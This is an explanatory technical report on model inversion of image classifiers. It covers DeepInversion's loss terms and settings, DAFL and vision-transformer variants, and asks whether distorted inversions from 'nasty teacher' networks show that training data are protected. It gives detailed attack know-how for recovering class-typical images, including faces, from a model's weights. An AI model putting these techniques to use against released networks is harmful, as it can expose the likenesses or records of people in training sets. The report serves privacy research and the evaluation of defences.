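# Model inversion with DeepInversion, and whether distorted inversions show that a classifier's training data are protected

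## What inverting a classifier means and what could leak

Model inversion is a family of methods that work backwards from a trained model to the kind of data it was trained on. The models discussed here are image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return a score for every class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog or car. Owners of such networks often release the network but withhold the training photographs. They then assume the photographs will stay private, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a benchmark of attempts to recover such photographs from trained models.

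Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepInversion in *Dreaming to Distill* as a way to train new networks from old ones when the original photographs were missing. The method starts from random noise and uses only the trained network to produce recognisable pictures of a chosen class. Because this process might also reveal the pictures the network was trained on, it has become a test of whether a network's training data are safe.

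### Scores, temperatures and students

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total. Before doing so one can divide every logit by a number *T*, the temperature. In the notation of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the probability of class *i* is

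$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of that class. Suppose a photograph of a cat yields logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for car.

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability at *T* = 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Probability at *T* = 4 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

The classes rank in the same order at both temperatures. The higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly, so the scores of the wrong classes become large enough to affect a calculation.

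Two measures of error recur in this subject. Cross-entropy, in its simplest use, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is 0.13 for the cat above at *T* = 1, and would be 2.13 if the picture had shown a dog. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole lists of probabilities, *p* and *q*, by summing $p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$ over the classes, and it is zero only when the lists agree. If a second network also gives the cat photograph 54.7% for cat at *T* = 4 but swaps the figures for dog and car, cross-entropy with the label "cat" is the same for both networks. The KL divergence between them is 0.21, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong classes.

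Knowledge distillation exploits exactly those wrong-class scores. A trained network, the teacher, labels a set of images with its softened probabilities, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. The reason for bothering with wrong answers is that they carry information about resemblance. A BMW, in the example Hinton and colleagues give, has little chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far better chance than of passing for a carrot. The usual loss for the student, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) write it in *Undistillable*, is a weighted sum:

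$$\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher},\text{student}) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{cross-entropy}(\text{student},\text{true label})$$

with both networks at temperature *T* in the KL part, and α commonly at 0.9. The factor $T^2$ is there because softening shrinks the gradients by about that much.

A network's soft scores can teach another network about a class it has never seen. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's scores at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train a student network. After they adjusted a single number that controlled how readily the student answered "3", which they tuned on the test images, it classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly.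 The student had learned about 3s from the small scores the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

Distillation ordinarily needs real images, though they can be unlabelled. Data-free distillation replaces them with synthetic inputs generated using the teacher, and Yin and colleagues built DeepInversion for this purpose.

DeepInversion depends on batch normalisation, a component of most modern image classifiers that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. A layer of an image network consists of channels, each holding the responses of one learned filter across the picture. During training, batch normalisation takes the mean and variance of each channel over the current batch of images, and rescales the channel to mean 0 and variance 1 before applying a learned scale and shift. The finished network may receive only one image at a time,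 so it uses a fixed mean and variance estimated over many training batches. Anyone who has the network's file therefore has these two numbers for each channel, called the batch-normalisation statistics, which summarise the channel's responses to the training images as a whole. They are averages over the whole training set, so no single photograph determines them.

### Gradient descent on the picture

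Training a network means finding weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, that make the loss small. Gradient descent computes whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights a little accordingly, and repeats this over many batches of images without changing the images themselves.

Inversion holds the network's weights fixed and changes the image. The attacker picks a class, say cat, and runs an image of random noise through the network. The loss is high at first because the network assigns the noise a low probability of being a cat. The calculus that gives the slope of the loss for every weight also gives it for every pixel value (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them), so the attacker can adjust the pixels to reduce the loss, and repeat until the network classifies the image as a cat with near certainty. The result is called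 an inversion image. Training solves $\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)$, where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, *x* an image and *y* its label. Inversion minimises the same loss over *x* instead of θ, solving $\min_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)$.

The result of that formula need not look like a cat, because many arrangements of pixels get a high cat score and most of them mean nothing to a person. Without a further constraint, the search on deep networks tends to end in such patterns, according to *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024). Attackers therefore add a penalty, $\lambda\mathcal{R}(x)$, that grows as the picture looks less like a natural image, for instance when neighbouring pixels differ too sharply. DeepInversion adds a penalty of this kind that uses the batch-normalisation statistics. So the look of an inverted image depends on both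 the network and the penalties and settings the attacker chose, and either could cause a poor picture.

The idea began outside image recognition. In 2014 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that set doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, and inferred patients' genetic markers from the model, the dose and some harmless facts about the patient. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), who tell this history in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, count it as the first model inversion attack. A year later Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart applied the idea to faces, running gradient descent directly on the pixels of greyscale images against a shallow face-recognition network. At about the same time Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), at Google, developed much the same procedure because they were curious about what networks learn. *Inceptionism*, their blog post behind the technique known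 as DeepDream, describes how they altered random noise to make a network classify it as a banana. This worked badly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated. Their images of dumbbells included muscular arms, and they guessed that the network may never have been trained on a dumbbell without an arm. Such images reveal something the training photographs had in common, but they do not identify any individual photograph.

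### What an outsider could come away with

People who worry about released networks have several losses in mind, and the word "leak" covers them all.

An outsider might obtain a working copy of the classifier, meaning their own network that performs about as well. This is usually called model stealing or model extraction, and distillation is one way to do it. The owner loses a commercial advantage, but the people in the photographs need not lose anything, because the copy can work without containing a picture of anyone. The student that recognised 3s, for example, learned the class from scores and held no image of it.

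The outsider might instead obtain class-typical images, which show the features the classifier associates with a class without matching any one training image. The early face attack is an example. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes that attack's output as an average of the features that characterise a class, and Zhou and colleagues likewise list the attack as recovering a class-representative image.

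Record reconstruction, the recovery of a particular training image or a close copy of it, is usually the most serious harm to the person photographed. In a related attack, membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. This alone can cause harm, for example by revealing a person's diagnosis when every record in the set belongs to someone with the same disease.

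Early evidence that inversion can reveal what is typical of a class without revealing individual training records comes from the warfarin model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* points out that inversion guessed the genetic markers of patients in the training set only about 4% more accurately than those of other patients. Nearly everything the attack revealed came from the correlation between genes and doses in the population, so it would have revealed nearly as much about someone whose data were never used. The paper also applied the 2015 method to a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, horse and truck. The resulting images showed no recognisable object, and the paper predicted similar results for other models.

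That prediction turned out to be wrong, since DeepInversion later produced recognisable animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 classifiers. But the 2016 argument contained two claims: that inversion images of a varied class are meaningless, and that they are not training images. Better images refute only the first, because a sharp, convincing image of a horse may still not be a copy of any training photograph.

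Whether a class-typical image does harm depends on what the class contains. An image typical of "car" shows only general features of cars, such as wheels and windows. In a face-recognition network, each class contains photographs of one person, so the typical image is a likeness of that person. A stranger could use it to pick the person out of a crowd, even though it does not reproduce any single training photograph.

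Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) discuss several intermediate cases in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, a study of networks that many parties train jointly. Images typical of "horse" reveal little, although they do show that the class contains animals if its name is a meaningless code. Synthetic medical records typical of a general practice may disclose nothing of interest, but if every patient in the training set has cancer, the synthetic patients will too, and in some settings that matters. For a class made up of pictures of one woman, Alice, they show a photograph beside a generated face that was not in the training set and that they consider essentially indistinguishable from it. They concede that some would deny this is a violation, as the attacker may not have Alice's exact face, but few people in Alice's position would find that reassuring. A defence that blocks record reconstruction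 can still let an attacker generate her likeness, and one that spoils class-typical images does not necessarily prevent the reconstruction of her actual photographs.

Researchers do not consistently use separate terms for these outcomes. Wen and colleagues reserve "data reconstruction" for recovery of the training set, ideally all of it, and complain that the field has no agreed definition. Yet their benchmark includes the 2015 face attack, DeepDream and DeepInversion, although they note that some researchers think inversion yields only one representative sample per class. Zhou and colleagues define inversion to cover the recovery of both training examples and sensitive characteristics. A statement that a network "prevents reconstruction" could therefore mean two different things.

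### The access that pixel optimisation needs

An attacker's options also depend on their access to the network. White-box access means having its architecture and weights, so the attacker can compute gradients through it. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be a full list of probabilities or just the predicted class. Optimising pixels by gradient descent requires white-box access, because the gradient for each pixel is computed by passing the error back through every layer. DeepInversion also needs white-box access to read the batch-normalisation statistics stored in the network. Attackers with black-box access have to estimate gradients from repeated queries, search by trial and error, or train a substitute network and invert that.

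Ma and colleagues motivate their work with models that companies release as black boxes, and describe DeepInversion as a method in which the student has access only to the teacher's probabilities. That is true of the student's training, but generating the images requires the teacher's model file. An owner who offers only a query service therefore already blocks DeepInversion in its original form, whatever network the service uses, so a test with DeepInversion is informative about an attacker who has the file.

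Ma and colleagues ran such a test. To prevent copying, they had built a "nasty teacher", a classifier that stays accurate but gives misleading scores to the wrong classes, so that student networks learn badly from it. They also applied DeepInversion to an ordinary network and a nasty teacher, both trained on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network gave clear pictures, while the nasty teacher gave distorted ones with features of the wrong categories. They concluded from this comparison that nasty teachers prevent illegal data reconstruction. This report examines whether that conclusion follows.

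## How DeepInversion turns noise into images of a class

DeepInversion needs the teacher's file and a list of classes to draw. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues go through these steps:

1. Fill 256 images of 32 by 32 pixels with Gaussian noise, drawing each pixel value independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and assign each image a target class.
2. Run the whole batch through the teacher. Read off the class probabilities and, at each convolutional layer, compute the mean and variance of every channel over the batch.
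3. Combine these into a single number, the loss. It is high when the teacher does not recognise the target classes, when the pictures are rough, and when the means and variances differ from the batch-normalisation statistics stored in the file.
4. Compute the slope of the loss for every pixel of every image, and move all the pixels a small distance downhill.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has had 2,000 updates, then stop and keep the images.

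The search stops after a fixed number of steps, without checking whether the images are recognizable, so it produces 256 images even if it has gone wrong.

The noise has the same scale as the network's ordinary input. Before feeding a photograph to a network, engineers usually subtract the average colour and divide by the typical spread, so a pixel value of 0 means "average" and most values lie within about two units of it. For ImageNet, which has some 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the red values run from −2.12 (no red at all) to 2.25 (full red). Optimising the pixels can push values outside these limits and produce colours that no photograph could contain. In one ImageNet experiment, Yin and colleagues clipped the values to the possible range and found that student networks learned better from the resulting images. On ImageNet, they also randomly flipped the images and shifted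 them by up to 30 pixels before each forward pass, which makes it harder for the search to settle on a pattern that works in only one position.

### The terms of the loss

Written out in full, the problem is

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\;\; \mathcal{L}(\hat{x},y)+a\,V(\hat{x})+b\,N(\hat{x})+c\,F(\hat{x})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the batch of synthetic images, *y* the target classes, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the attacker sets.

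The classification loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the target class. It is the only term that depends on which class the attacker wants.

Total variation, $V$, measures roughness. The program shifts a copy of the image by one pixel, subtracts it from the original, and takes the ℓ2 norm of the difference (the square root of the sum of the squares). $V$ is the sum of these norms for one vertical, one horizontal and two diagonal shifts, so it is zero for a plain grey square and high for random noise.

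The term $N$ is the ℓ2 norm of the image. Since 0 stands for the average colour, minimising $N$ pulls every pixel gently towards that average and discourages extreme colours.

With only these three terms, the method is DeepDream. Yin and colleagues found that the two image penalties made the search more stable but left the pictures far from natural. Haroush, Hubara and colleagues (2019) report in *The Knowledge Within* that a similar method, which uses a class score and a smoothness penalty, is highly sensitive to its settings, though it often produces images that the network classifies with high confidence.

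DeepInversion's own contribution is the fourth term, $F$. Smoothness constrains the pixels and cross-entropy constrains the final output, but neither constrains the responses in the layers between. The feature term does:

$$F(\hat{x})=\sum_{l}\left\lVert \mu_l(\hat{x})-\mu_l^{\text{stored}}\right\rVert_2+\sum_{l}\left\lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat{x})-\sigma_l^{2\,\text{stored}}\right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})$ contain the mean and variance of each channel in layer *l* over the synthetic batch. The stored values are the batch-normalisation statistics.

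| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored mean | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Batch mean | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gap in means | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Stored variance | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Batch variance | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Gap in variances | −0.6 | 0 |

The means contribute $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.3^2}=0.5$ and the variances $\sqrt{0.6^2+0^2}=0.6$, so the layer adds 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 to the feature term. Both channels respond too strongly on average, and the responses of channel 1 are too uniform. Following the slope of this term changes the pixels to lower both means and spread out the responses of channel 1. The program repeats this calculation for every layer, from early ones that respond to edges and colours to late ones that respond to larger parts of objects, and adds up the results.

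Haroush and colleagues arrived at the same idea independently. They wanted synthetic images for quantisation, which shrinks a network by storing its numbers at lower precision. For each channel they compared two bell curves, one with the stored mean $m$ and variance $v$ and one with the batch's mean $m'$ and variance $v'$, using the KL divergence, which for bell curves comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{v+(m-m')^2}{v'}-1+\log\frac{v'}{v}\right]$$

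The two channels in the example score 0.49 and 0.18. This formula divides the gap in means by the batch's variance, so the gap of 0.3 in channel 2 adds almost as much to the score as the gap of 0.4 in channel 1, whose responses vary more. DeepInversion instead measures the gaps in raw units, so a channel with large responses can dominate its layer's score.

The feature term only partly determines how the network responds to the generated images. Yin and colleagues assume that each channel's responses follow a Gaussian distribution, which a mean and a variance describe completely. Without that assumption, many different patterns fit the same mean and variance. For example, a channel that sits at −1 half the time and at +1 the other half has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian. The stored statistics also describe each channel separately, so they reflect whether two channels tend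 to respond to the same photograph only indirectly, through later layers whose channels respond to combinations. Haroush and colleagues say they rely on the network's structure to preserve such relations.

The feature term also applies to the batch as a whole. If one image excites a channel too strongly, another can offset this by exciting it too weakly, so the gradient for each image depends on the other 255. The stored averages cover all the classes together, so a batch made up entirely of horses should have different averages from the whole of CIFAR-10, and the term penalises this difference. Haroush and colleagues note that the chosen classes shift the batch's statistics and that the optimisation then has to compensate.

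### Adaptive DeepInversion

A student that trains on near-identical pictures of horses will learn little about horses. To get more varied pictures, Yin and colleagues added a further penalty that brings the student into the loop, and named the result Adaptive DeepInversion:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{compete}}(\hat{x})=1-\mathrm{JS}\big(p_T(\hat{x}),p_S(\hat{x})\big)$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_T,p_S)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_T,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_S,M)\big),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(p_T+p_S)$$

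Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the class probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the same image. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, compares each of them with their average *M*. It is zero when $p_T$ and $p_S$ are equal and, with natural logarithms, is at most about 0.69.

Suppose the teacher gives an image 90% for horse and 10% for deer, and the student gives it 10% for horse and 90% for deer. The average is 50% for each, both KL divergences are 0.37, and the penalty is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. If the student gave the same probabilities as the teacher, the penalty would be 1, so the loss is lower when the two disagree. The classification loss still rises when the teacher stops classifying the image as a horse, so the optimization favors images that the teacher classifies correctly and the student does not.

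The program then alternates between making pictures and training the student. In the CIFAR-10 runs with a VGG-11 teacher (an older, fairly plain image network), it made a new batch about four times per pass of student training, trained the student on it at once, and added it to a growing pool. Otherwise, the student trained on random earlier batches. Over 250 passes, the program made about 1,000 batches, or 256,000 synthetic images, five times as many as the real photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. As the student improved, new pictures had to contain different features. For ImageNet's class of hand-held computers, the added term brought out features of hands.

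Someone who only wants to see what a network reveals can leave this term out, since plain DeepInversion requires no student.

### Settings and computing cost

In their main experiments, Yin and colleagues used Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value, with the following settings.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
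| Images per batch | 256 | 1,216 |
| Updates per batch | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Step size (learning rate) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight of total variation | 0.000025 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of the ℓ2 term | 0.00000003 | 0 or 0.01 |
| Weight of the feature term | 1, 5, 10 or 100 | 0.01 |
| Weight of the competition term (Adaptive only) | 10 | 0.2 |

The weight of the feature term differs by a factor of up to 10,000 between the two columns. No theory determines these weights. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues tried a grid of values and chose among them by how accurate the resulting students were, not by how faithful the images were. When they used DeepInversion to help an ImageNet network learn new classes, they chose weights that brought all the terms to a similar size, then adjusted them by the look of the images. They used a feature weight of 0.1 for one network and 0.03 for another, with 10,000 updates.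 They also observed that the style of the images varies with the settings.

An attacker who reuses one network's settings on another may therefore get bad pictures only because the settings do not suit it.

Making the ImageNet pictures took a lot of computation. Eight V100 processors (data-centre chips made by NVIDIA) needed two hours to produce a batch of 1,216, or about 47 seconds of one chip's time per picture. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of pictures, and making 215,000 from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, took 2,800 chip-hours. A faster schedule runs 2,000 updates at 112 by 112 pixels, enlarges the result to full size by repeating pixels, and then runs another 1,000 updates. This cut the time to about four seconds per picture and the total to 260 chip-hours.

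Those totals are for training a student network. An attacker who is only curious about a network needs far less computing time. At four seconds per image, generating one image for every ImageNet class takes just over an hour on a single chip.

### DAFL trains a generator instead

Pixel optimisation starts over with every batch. In *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) objected to earlier methods of this kind because each synthetic image is a separate optimisation problem, which makes it hard to produce enough images. Their alternative, DAFL, trains a second network to generate them.

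The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which pit two networks against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real photographs. A discriminator needs real photographs to learn from, and in this setting there are none. Chen and colleagues therefore put the trained teacher in the discriminator's place and left it fixed. The teacher has never learned to separate real from fake, so they replaced the usual loss with three others:

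$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{oh}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{a}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ie}},\qquad \alpha=0.1,\;\beta=5$$

The one-hot loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{oh}}$ is the cross-entropy between the teacher's prediction for a generated image and the class the teacher ranks first. It is low when the teacher confidently places the image in any one class. DeepInversion instead fixes the class beforehand.

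The activation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{a}}$ is the negative of the total size of the responses just before the teacher's final layer. Chen and colleagues reason that real images activate the learned filters more strongly than random input does, so the generator should be trained to produce images that cause strong responses.

The information entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ie}}$ keeps the classes balanced. The program averages the teacher's probability for each class over a batch to get $p_i$, then computes $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ for the *k* classes. With ten classes, the result is −0.23 if they appear equally often and 0 if every image falls into the same class. At a weight of β = 5, a generator that draws only the digit 1 therefore has a loss 1.15 higher than one that draws all ten digits equally often.

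Without this last term, nothing pushes the generator to produce more than one digit. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A student trained on the output of an untrained generator reached 88.01% accuracy. Training the generator with the one-hot loss alone lowered the student's accuracy to 78.77%. Adding the entropy loss raised it to 97.25%, and using all three losses raised it to 98.20%.

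The activation loss thus added about one point. *Robustness and Diversity Seeking Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) disputes its value and drops it as having no apparent useful effect, reporting that the loss, computed on a trained teacher, was −7.96 for MNIST but only −0.17 for CIFAR-10. This inference is weak, because a term can have a small value and still influence the generator. The paper has better evidence that DAFL is sensitive to the weight β. Training failed to converge when β was 500 and fluctuated strongly when it was 0.5.

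In each round, DAFL updates the generator, uses it to turn a new batch of random numbers into images, and trains the student to match the teacher on them. Once the generator is trained, running it once produces a new image. However, the training is long (2,000 passes for CIFAR-10), and Yin and colleagues judged the images unrecognisable. DAFL does not train the generator to match the stored statistics.

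DAFL needs white-box access to the teacher, as DeepInversion does, although Chen and colleagues present it as suited to teachers whose architecture and parameters are unknown apart from the input and output. To update the generator, the program has to pass the error back through the teacher's layers, and the activation loss uses responses from inside the teacher.

A year and a half later, Luo, Sandler and colleagues (2020) combined the two approaches in *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation*. They trained a generator on a loss much like DeepInversion's, with cross-entropy for a chosen class, the two image penalties, and the gap between the batch's statistics and the stored ones. The generator could produce realistic cars, but on one occasion every car was red. They suspected that once the generator could produce an image that scored well with the teacher, it kept producing that image.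 They therefore trained several generators and divided the classes among them. For these generators, they replaced the stored statistics with separate means and variances for each class, which batch-normalisation layers do not hold.

All these generators start untrained and learn only from the teacher. Later attacks use generators already trained on real photographs, so they also draw on outside information about, for example, what a face looks like.

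### When the stored statistics are missing

The idea of matching a network's internal statistics predates DeepInversion. In 2017 Raphael Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tried to reconstruct training data from the means and standard deviations of each layer's responses, but someone first had to record these while running the original data through the network. Chen and colleagues remark that most trained networks come without such a record. Yin and colleagues noticed that networks with batch normalisation already store similar statistics.

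A network's owner cannot simply delete its batch normalisation statistics, because the network uses them to process every input. But the owner can merge them arithmetically into the neighbouring weights, as engineers often do to speed up a finished network, and an attacker then cannot read them directly. Networks built without batch normalisation have no such statistics to read.

One answer is to measure the means and variances again. Yin and colleagues took a VGG-11 teacher that scored 92.34% on CIFAR-10 and ran a random sample of the original training images through it. They used the means and variances computed from that sample as the targets for DeepInversion, instead of the teacher's stored values. The figures below are the accuracies of students trained on the resulting images.

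| Source of the statistics | DeepInversion | Adaptive DeepInversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 real image | 61.78% | 84.28% |
| 10 real images | 80.94% | 89.99% |
| 100 real images | 83.64% | 90.52% |
| 1,000 real images | 84.53% | 90.62% |
| Stored in the network | 84.44% | 90.68% |

Means and variances computed from a random sample of 100 training images, 0.2% of the training set, work almost as well as the stored statistics, and those computed from 1,000 images work equally well. This is expected of averages, because a channel responds at many positions in each image, so 100 images are enough to estimate its mean and variance fairly well. The result also shows that the stored statistics contain little information about any one image.

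The experiment does not fully show what an outsider could do, because its sample came from the training set. An outsider would not usually have a hundred of the private photographs. Similar pictures from elsewhere might work, but Yin and colleagues did not test that here.

### Inverting vision transformers

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which have no batch-normalisation layers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture becomes 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds an extra class token from which it reads its answer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. The network computes the weights anew for each picture, and they show how much each patch contributes to the class token. Transformers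 ordinarily normalise each input separately and keep no running averages of the training data, so DeepInversion's feature term has nothing to match.

Two recent methods drop the feature term without replacing it. In *Sparse Model Inversion*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) keep the cross-entropy for the target class and the total-variation penalty, which has a weight of 0.0001, and run 4,000 updates at a step size of 0.25. They still call the basic version DeepInversion, although without the feature term its loss is closer to DeepDream's. An attacker needs the transformer's weights and a target class, but no feature statistics.

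Hu and colleagues sped up the inversion of large transformers, where each update is slow. They found that much of the computation went into background patches that stayed close to the initial noise. In one test, the background patches reduced the classification loss only from 10.78 to 10.69, while the foreground patches reduced it from 10.78 to 0.12. After 50, 100, 200 and 300 updates, their method averages the class token's attention weights across the last layer's attention heads and discards the 30% of remaining patches with the lowest weights. The forward pass already computes these weights, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. About 47 of the 196 patches are left at the end, and the final picture shows pieces of an object on black. On the larger of two transformers, the method ran 3.79 times as fast as inverting the whole picture.

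Hu and colleagues also argue for dropping the background because networks often learn accidental associations, such as water behind a waterbird, and inversion then reproduces the water along with the bird. In their examples, a sunflower appeared with a gardener and a bird with mountains and a lake. They call this hallucination, though the scenery may well have been typical of the training photographs.

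Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, use the same two losses and also have no substitute for stored statistics, but they dispute that the discarded patches are worthless. They kept random patches, or even those with the lowest attention, and continued updating them until the end of the 4,000 updates. Students learned as well from these as from the patches with the most attention. The images suggest that this is because patches with no recognisable content can develop it later. When they kept only the top part of a picture meant to show a bee, nothing in it was recognisable after 2,000 updates, but a bee was visible after 4,000.

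Their method therefore removes and saves the best patches instead of discarding the worst. With the division set to four, it removes the 49 patches with the most attention after the first 1,000 updates and stores them as one sparse picture. The remaining patches continue to change, and the method removes another 49 after 2,000 updates, after 3,000, and at the end, so one run produces four pictures. The teacher's confidence varies widely for the early pictures, as it does for real photographs, but is nearly always close to 100% for the last ones. The result evidently depends on when the search stops as well as on the network.

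At the speeds Heo and Choi report for DeiT-Base, a widely used vision transformer, making 128 full pictures takes about an hour on one graphics card. Sparse Model Inversion takes about 17 minutes to make 128 sparse pictures, and Patch Rebirth takes about 10.

Luo, Rui and colleagues (2025), in *InvCoSS*, keep DeepInversion's feature term and compute the statistics it needs. They train medical transformers on X-rays, CT scans and other types of image in turn, and want the network to retain what it learned in earlier stages without storing patients' scans. At the end of each stage, the data owner runs the trained network once over all the training images. This run computes the mean and variance of the responses at every transformer block, updating the totals batch by batch, and saves them with the model. *InvCoSS* later uses DeepInversion's formula to compare synthetic images with these saved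 values.

InvCoSS saves statistics that are in one way more detailed than batch normalisation's. A batch-normalisation layer averages a channel's responses across the whole picture into a single mean, while InvCoSS averages only over images and so keeps a separate mean and variance for each patch position.

These transformers are not classifiers, so there is no target class either. They were trained to fill in hidden parts of images. InvCoSS hides parts of a synthetic image, has the network fill them in, and uses the error as the main loss, which favours images that the network can complete correctly. Without target classes, the synthetic images tend to look alike, so InvCoSS adds a penalty that grows when the network's internal representation of a new image resembles those of earlier ones. It optimises a small generator and its random inputs together, because optimising the pixels of three-dimensional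 scans directly ran out of memory.

In place of batch-normalisation statistics, InvCoSS therefore needs a record made by someone who holds the real training data and runs all of it through the network. An outsider with only the transformer's weights cannot produce that record. If the owner passes it on with the model, as the method intends when one hospital's network moves to another, the recipient has a set of targets that an ordinary transformer's file would not contain. Luo, Rui and colleagues nevertheless consider privacy well preserved, because their synthetic images lack fine detail compared with real ones. They are inferring that the data are safe from how the images look, and only from images produced with their own settings.

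## How faithful the images from an ordinary classifier are

Yin and colleagues call DeepInversion's images high-fidelity, which could mean at least four things: other networks recognise them, the images score well on a standard formula, a student network learns well from them, or they closely match real training photographs. An image can meet one of these standards and fail the others, and only a close match with a training photograph would count as record reconstruction. The classifiers discussed here have no defence against copying or inversion.

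### Recognition by other networks

DeepInversion changes an image until the network assigns it to the intended class, so the same network's correct classification of the result is little evidence that the image is faithful. Yin and colleagues therefore inverted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested the images on four other ImageNet networks. The table shows how often each network assigned an image to the intended class.

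| Network | DeepInversion images | DeepDream images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the inverted network) | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

ResNet-50 classified every DeepDream image correctly, but VGG-11 classified only one in fifteen correctly. Most of the features ResNet-50 used to recognize those images were specific to that network. DeepInversion's images evidently contain features that networks of several designs have learned to use.

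Those features need not be ones that a person would notice. All five networks learned from the same photographs and labels, and patterns that fool one network often fool others with similar training. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) studied face recognition in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*. They collected reconstructed faces that did not resemble the intended person and gave them to a second network trained on the same people. In three tests, the second network identified 74%, 89% and 98% of them as the intended person, compared with less than 1% of photographs of strangers. The percentages do not carry over to DeepInversion, because these attacks searched a pretrained image generator and Ho and colleagues picked out the failures. But they show that a second network's agreement is weak evidence that people would see a likeness.

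Inversion images are also easier to classify than photographs. Heo and Choi compared 10,000 of them with real CIFAR-10 photographs, using a vision transformer as the teacher. The teacher's confidence was nearly always close to 100% for images from ordinary inversion, but varied widely for the photographs. Gradient descent keeps adding whatever raises the score for "horse", whereas a real photograph may show a horse half hidden behind a fence.

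Recognition rates also ignore variety. A thousand copies of one convincing volcano would all pass.

### Inception Score and comparison with real photographs

The Inception Score is an attempt to measure quality and variety together. It uses the Inception network, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and for *N* images it equals

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x_n),\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

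where $p(y\mid x_n)$ is the list of class probabilities for image *n* and $p(y)$ is the average of those lists over all the images. Suppose the images cover ten classes equally and the network is certain about each image. Every KL divergence is then log 10, and the score is 10. If the network puts every image in the same class, or has no idea about any of them, the divergences are zero and the score is 1. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the score cannot exceed 1,000.

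DeepInversion's images scored 60.6 in Yin and colleagues' test, compared with 6.2 for DeepDream's. BigGAN, a generator trained directly on the ImageNet photographs, scored 178.0, and a deeper version of it scored 202.6. DeepInversion scored higher than three older generators that, like BigGAN, had learned from real photographs. The best of these scored 52.5, though all three produced smaller pictures than DeepInversion.

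The calculation uses no real photographs, and *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) describes the score as judging quality and diversity independently of real data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that the score relies on the assumption that a realistic image contains a meaningful object, so the Inception network will classify it confidently. This favours DeepInversion, which optimises its images for confident classification by a network trained on the same photographs as the Inception network. The score also measures variety only between classes, so a set that repeats one picture per class many times could get the maximum score.

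A newer measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), does use real photographs. It measures the distance between the Inception network's internal features for a set of real images and those for a set of generated images, so a lower score is better. *How to DP-fy Your Data* reports that FID is more robust than the Inception Score and agrees better with human judgements of quality.

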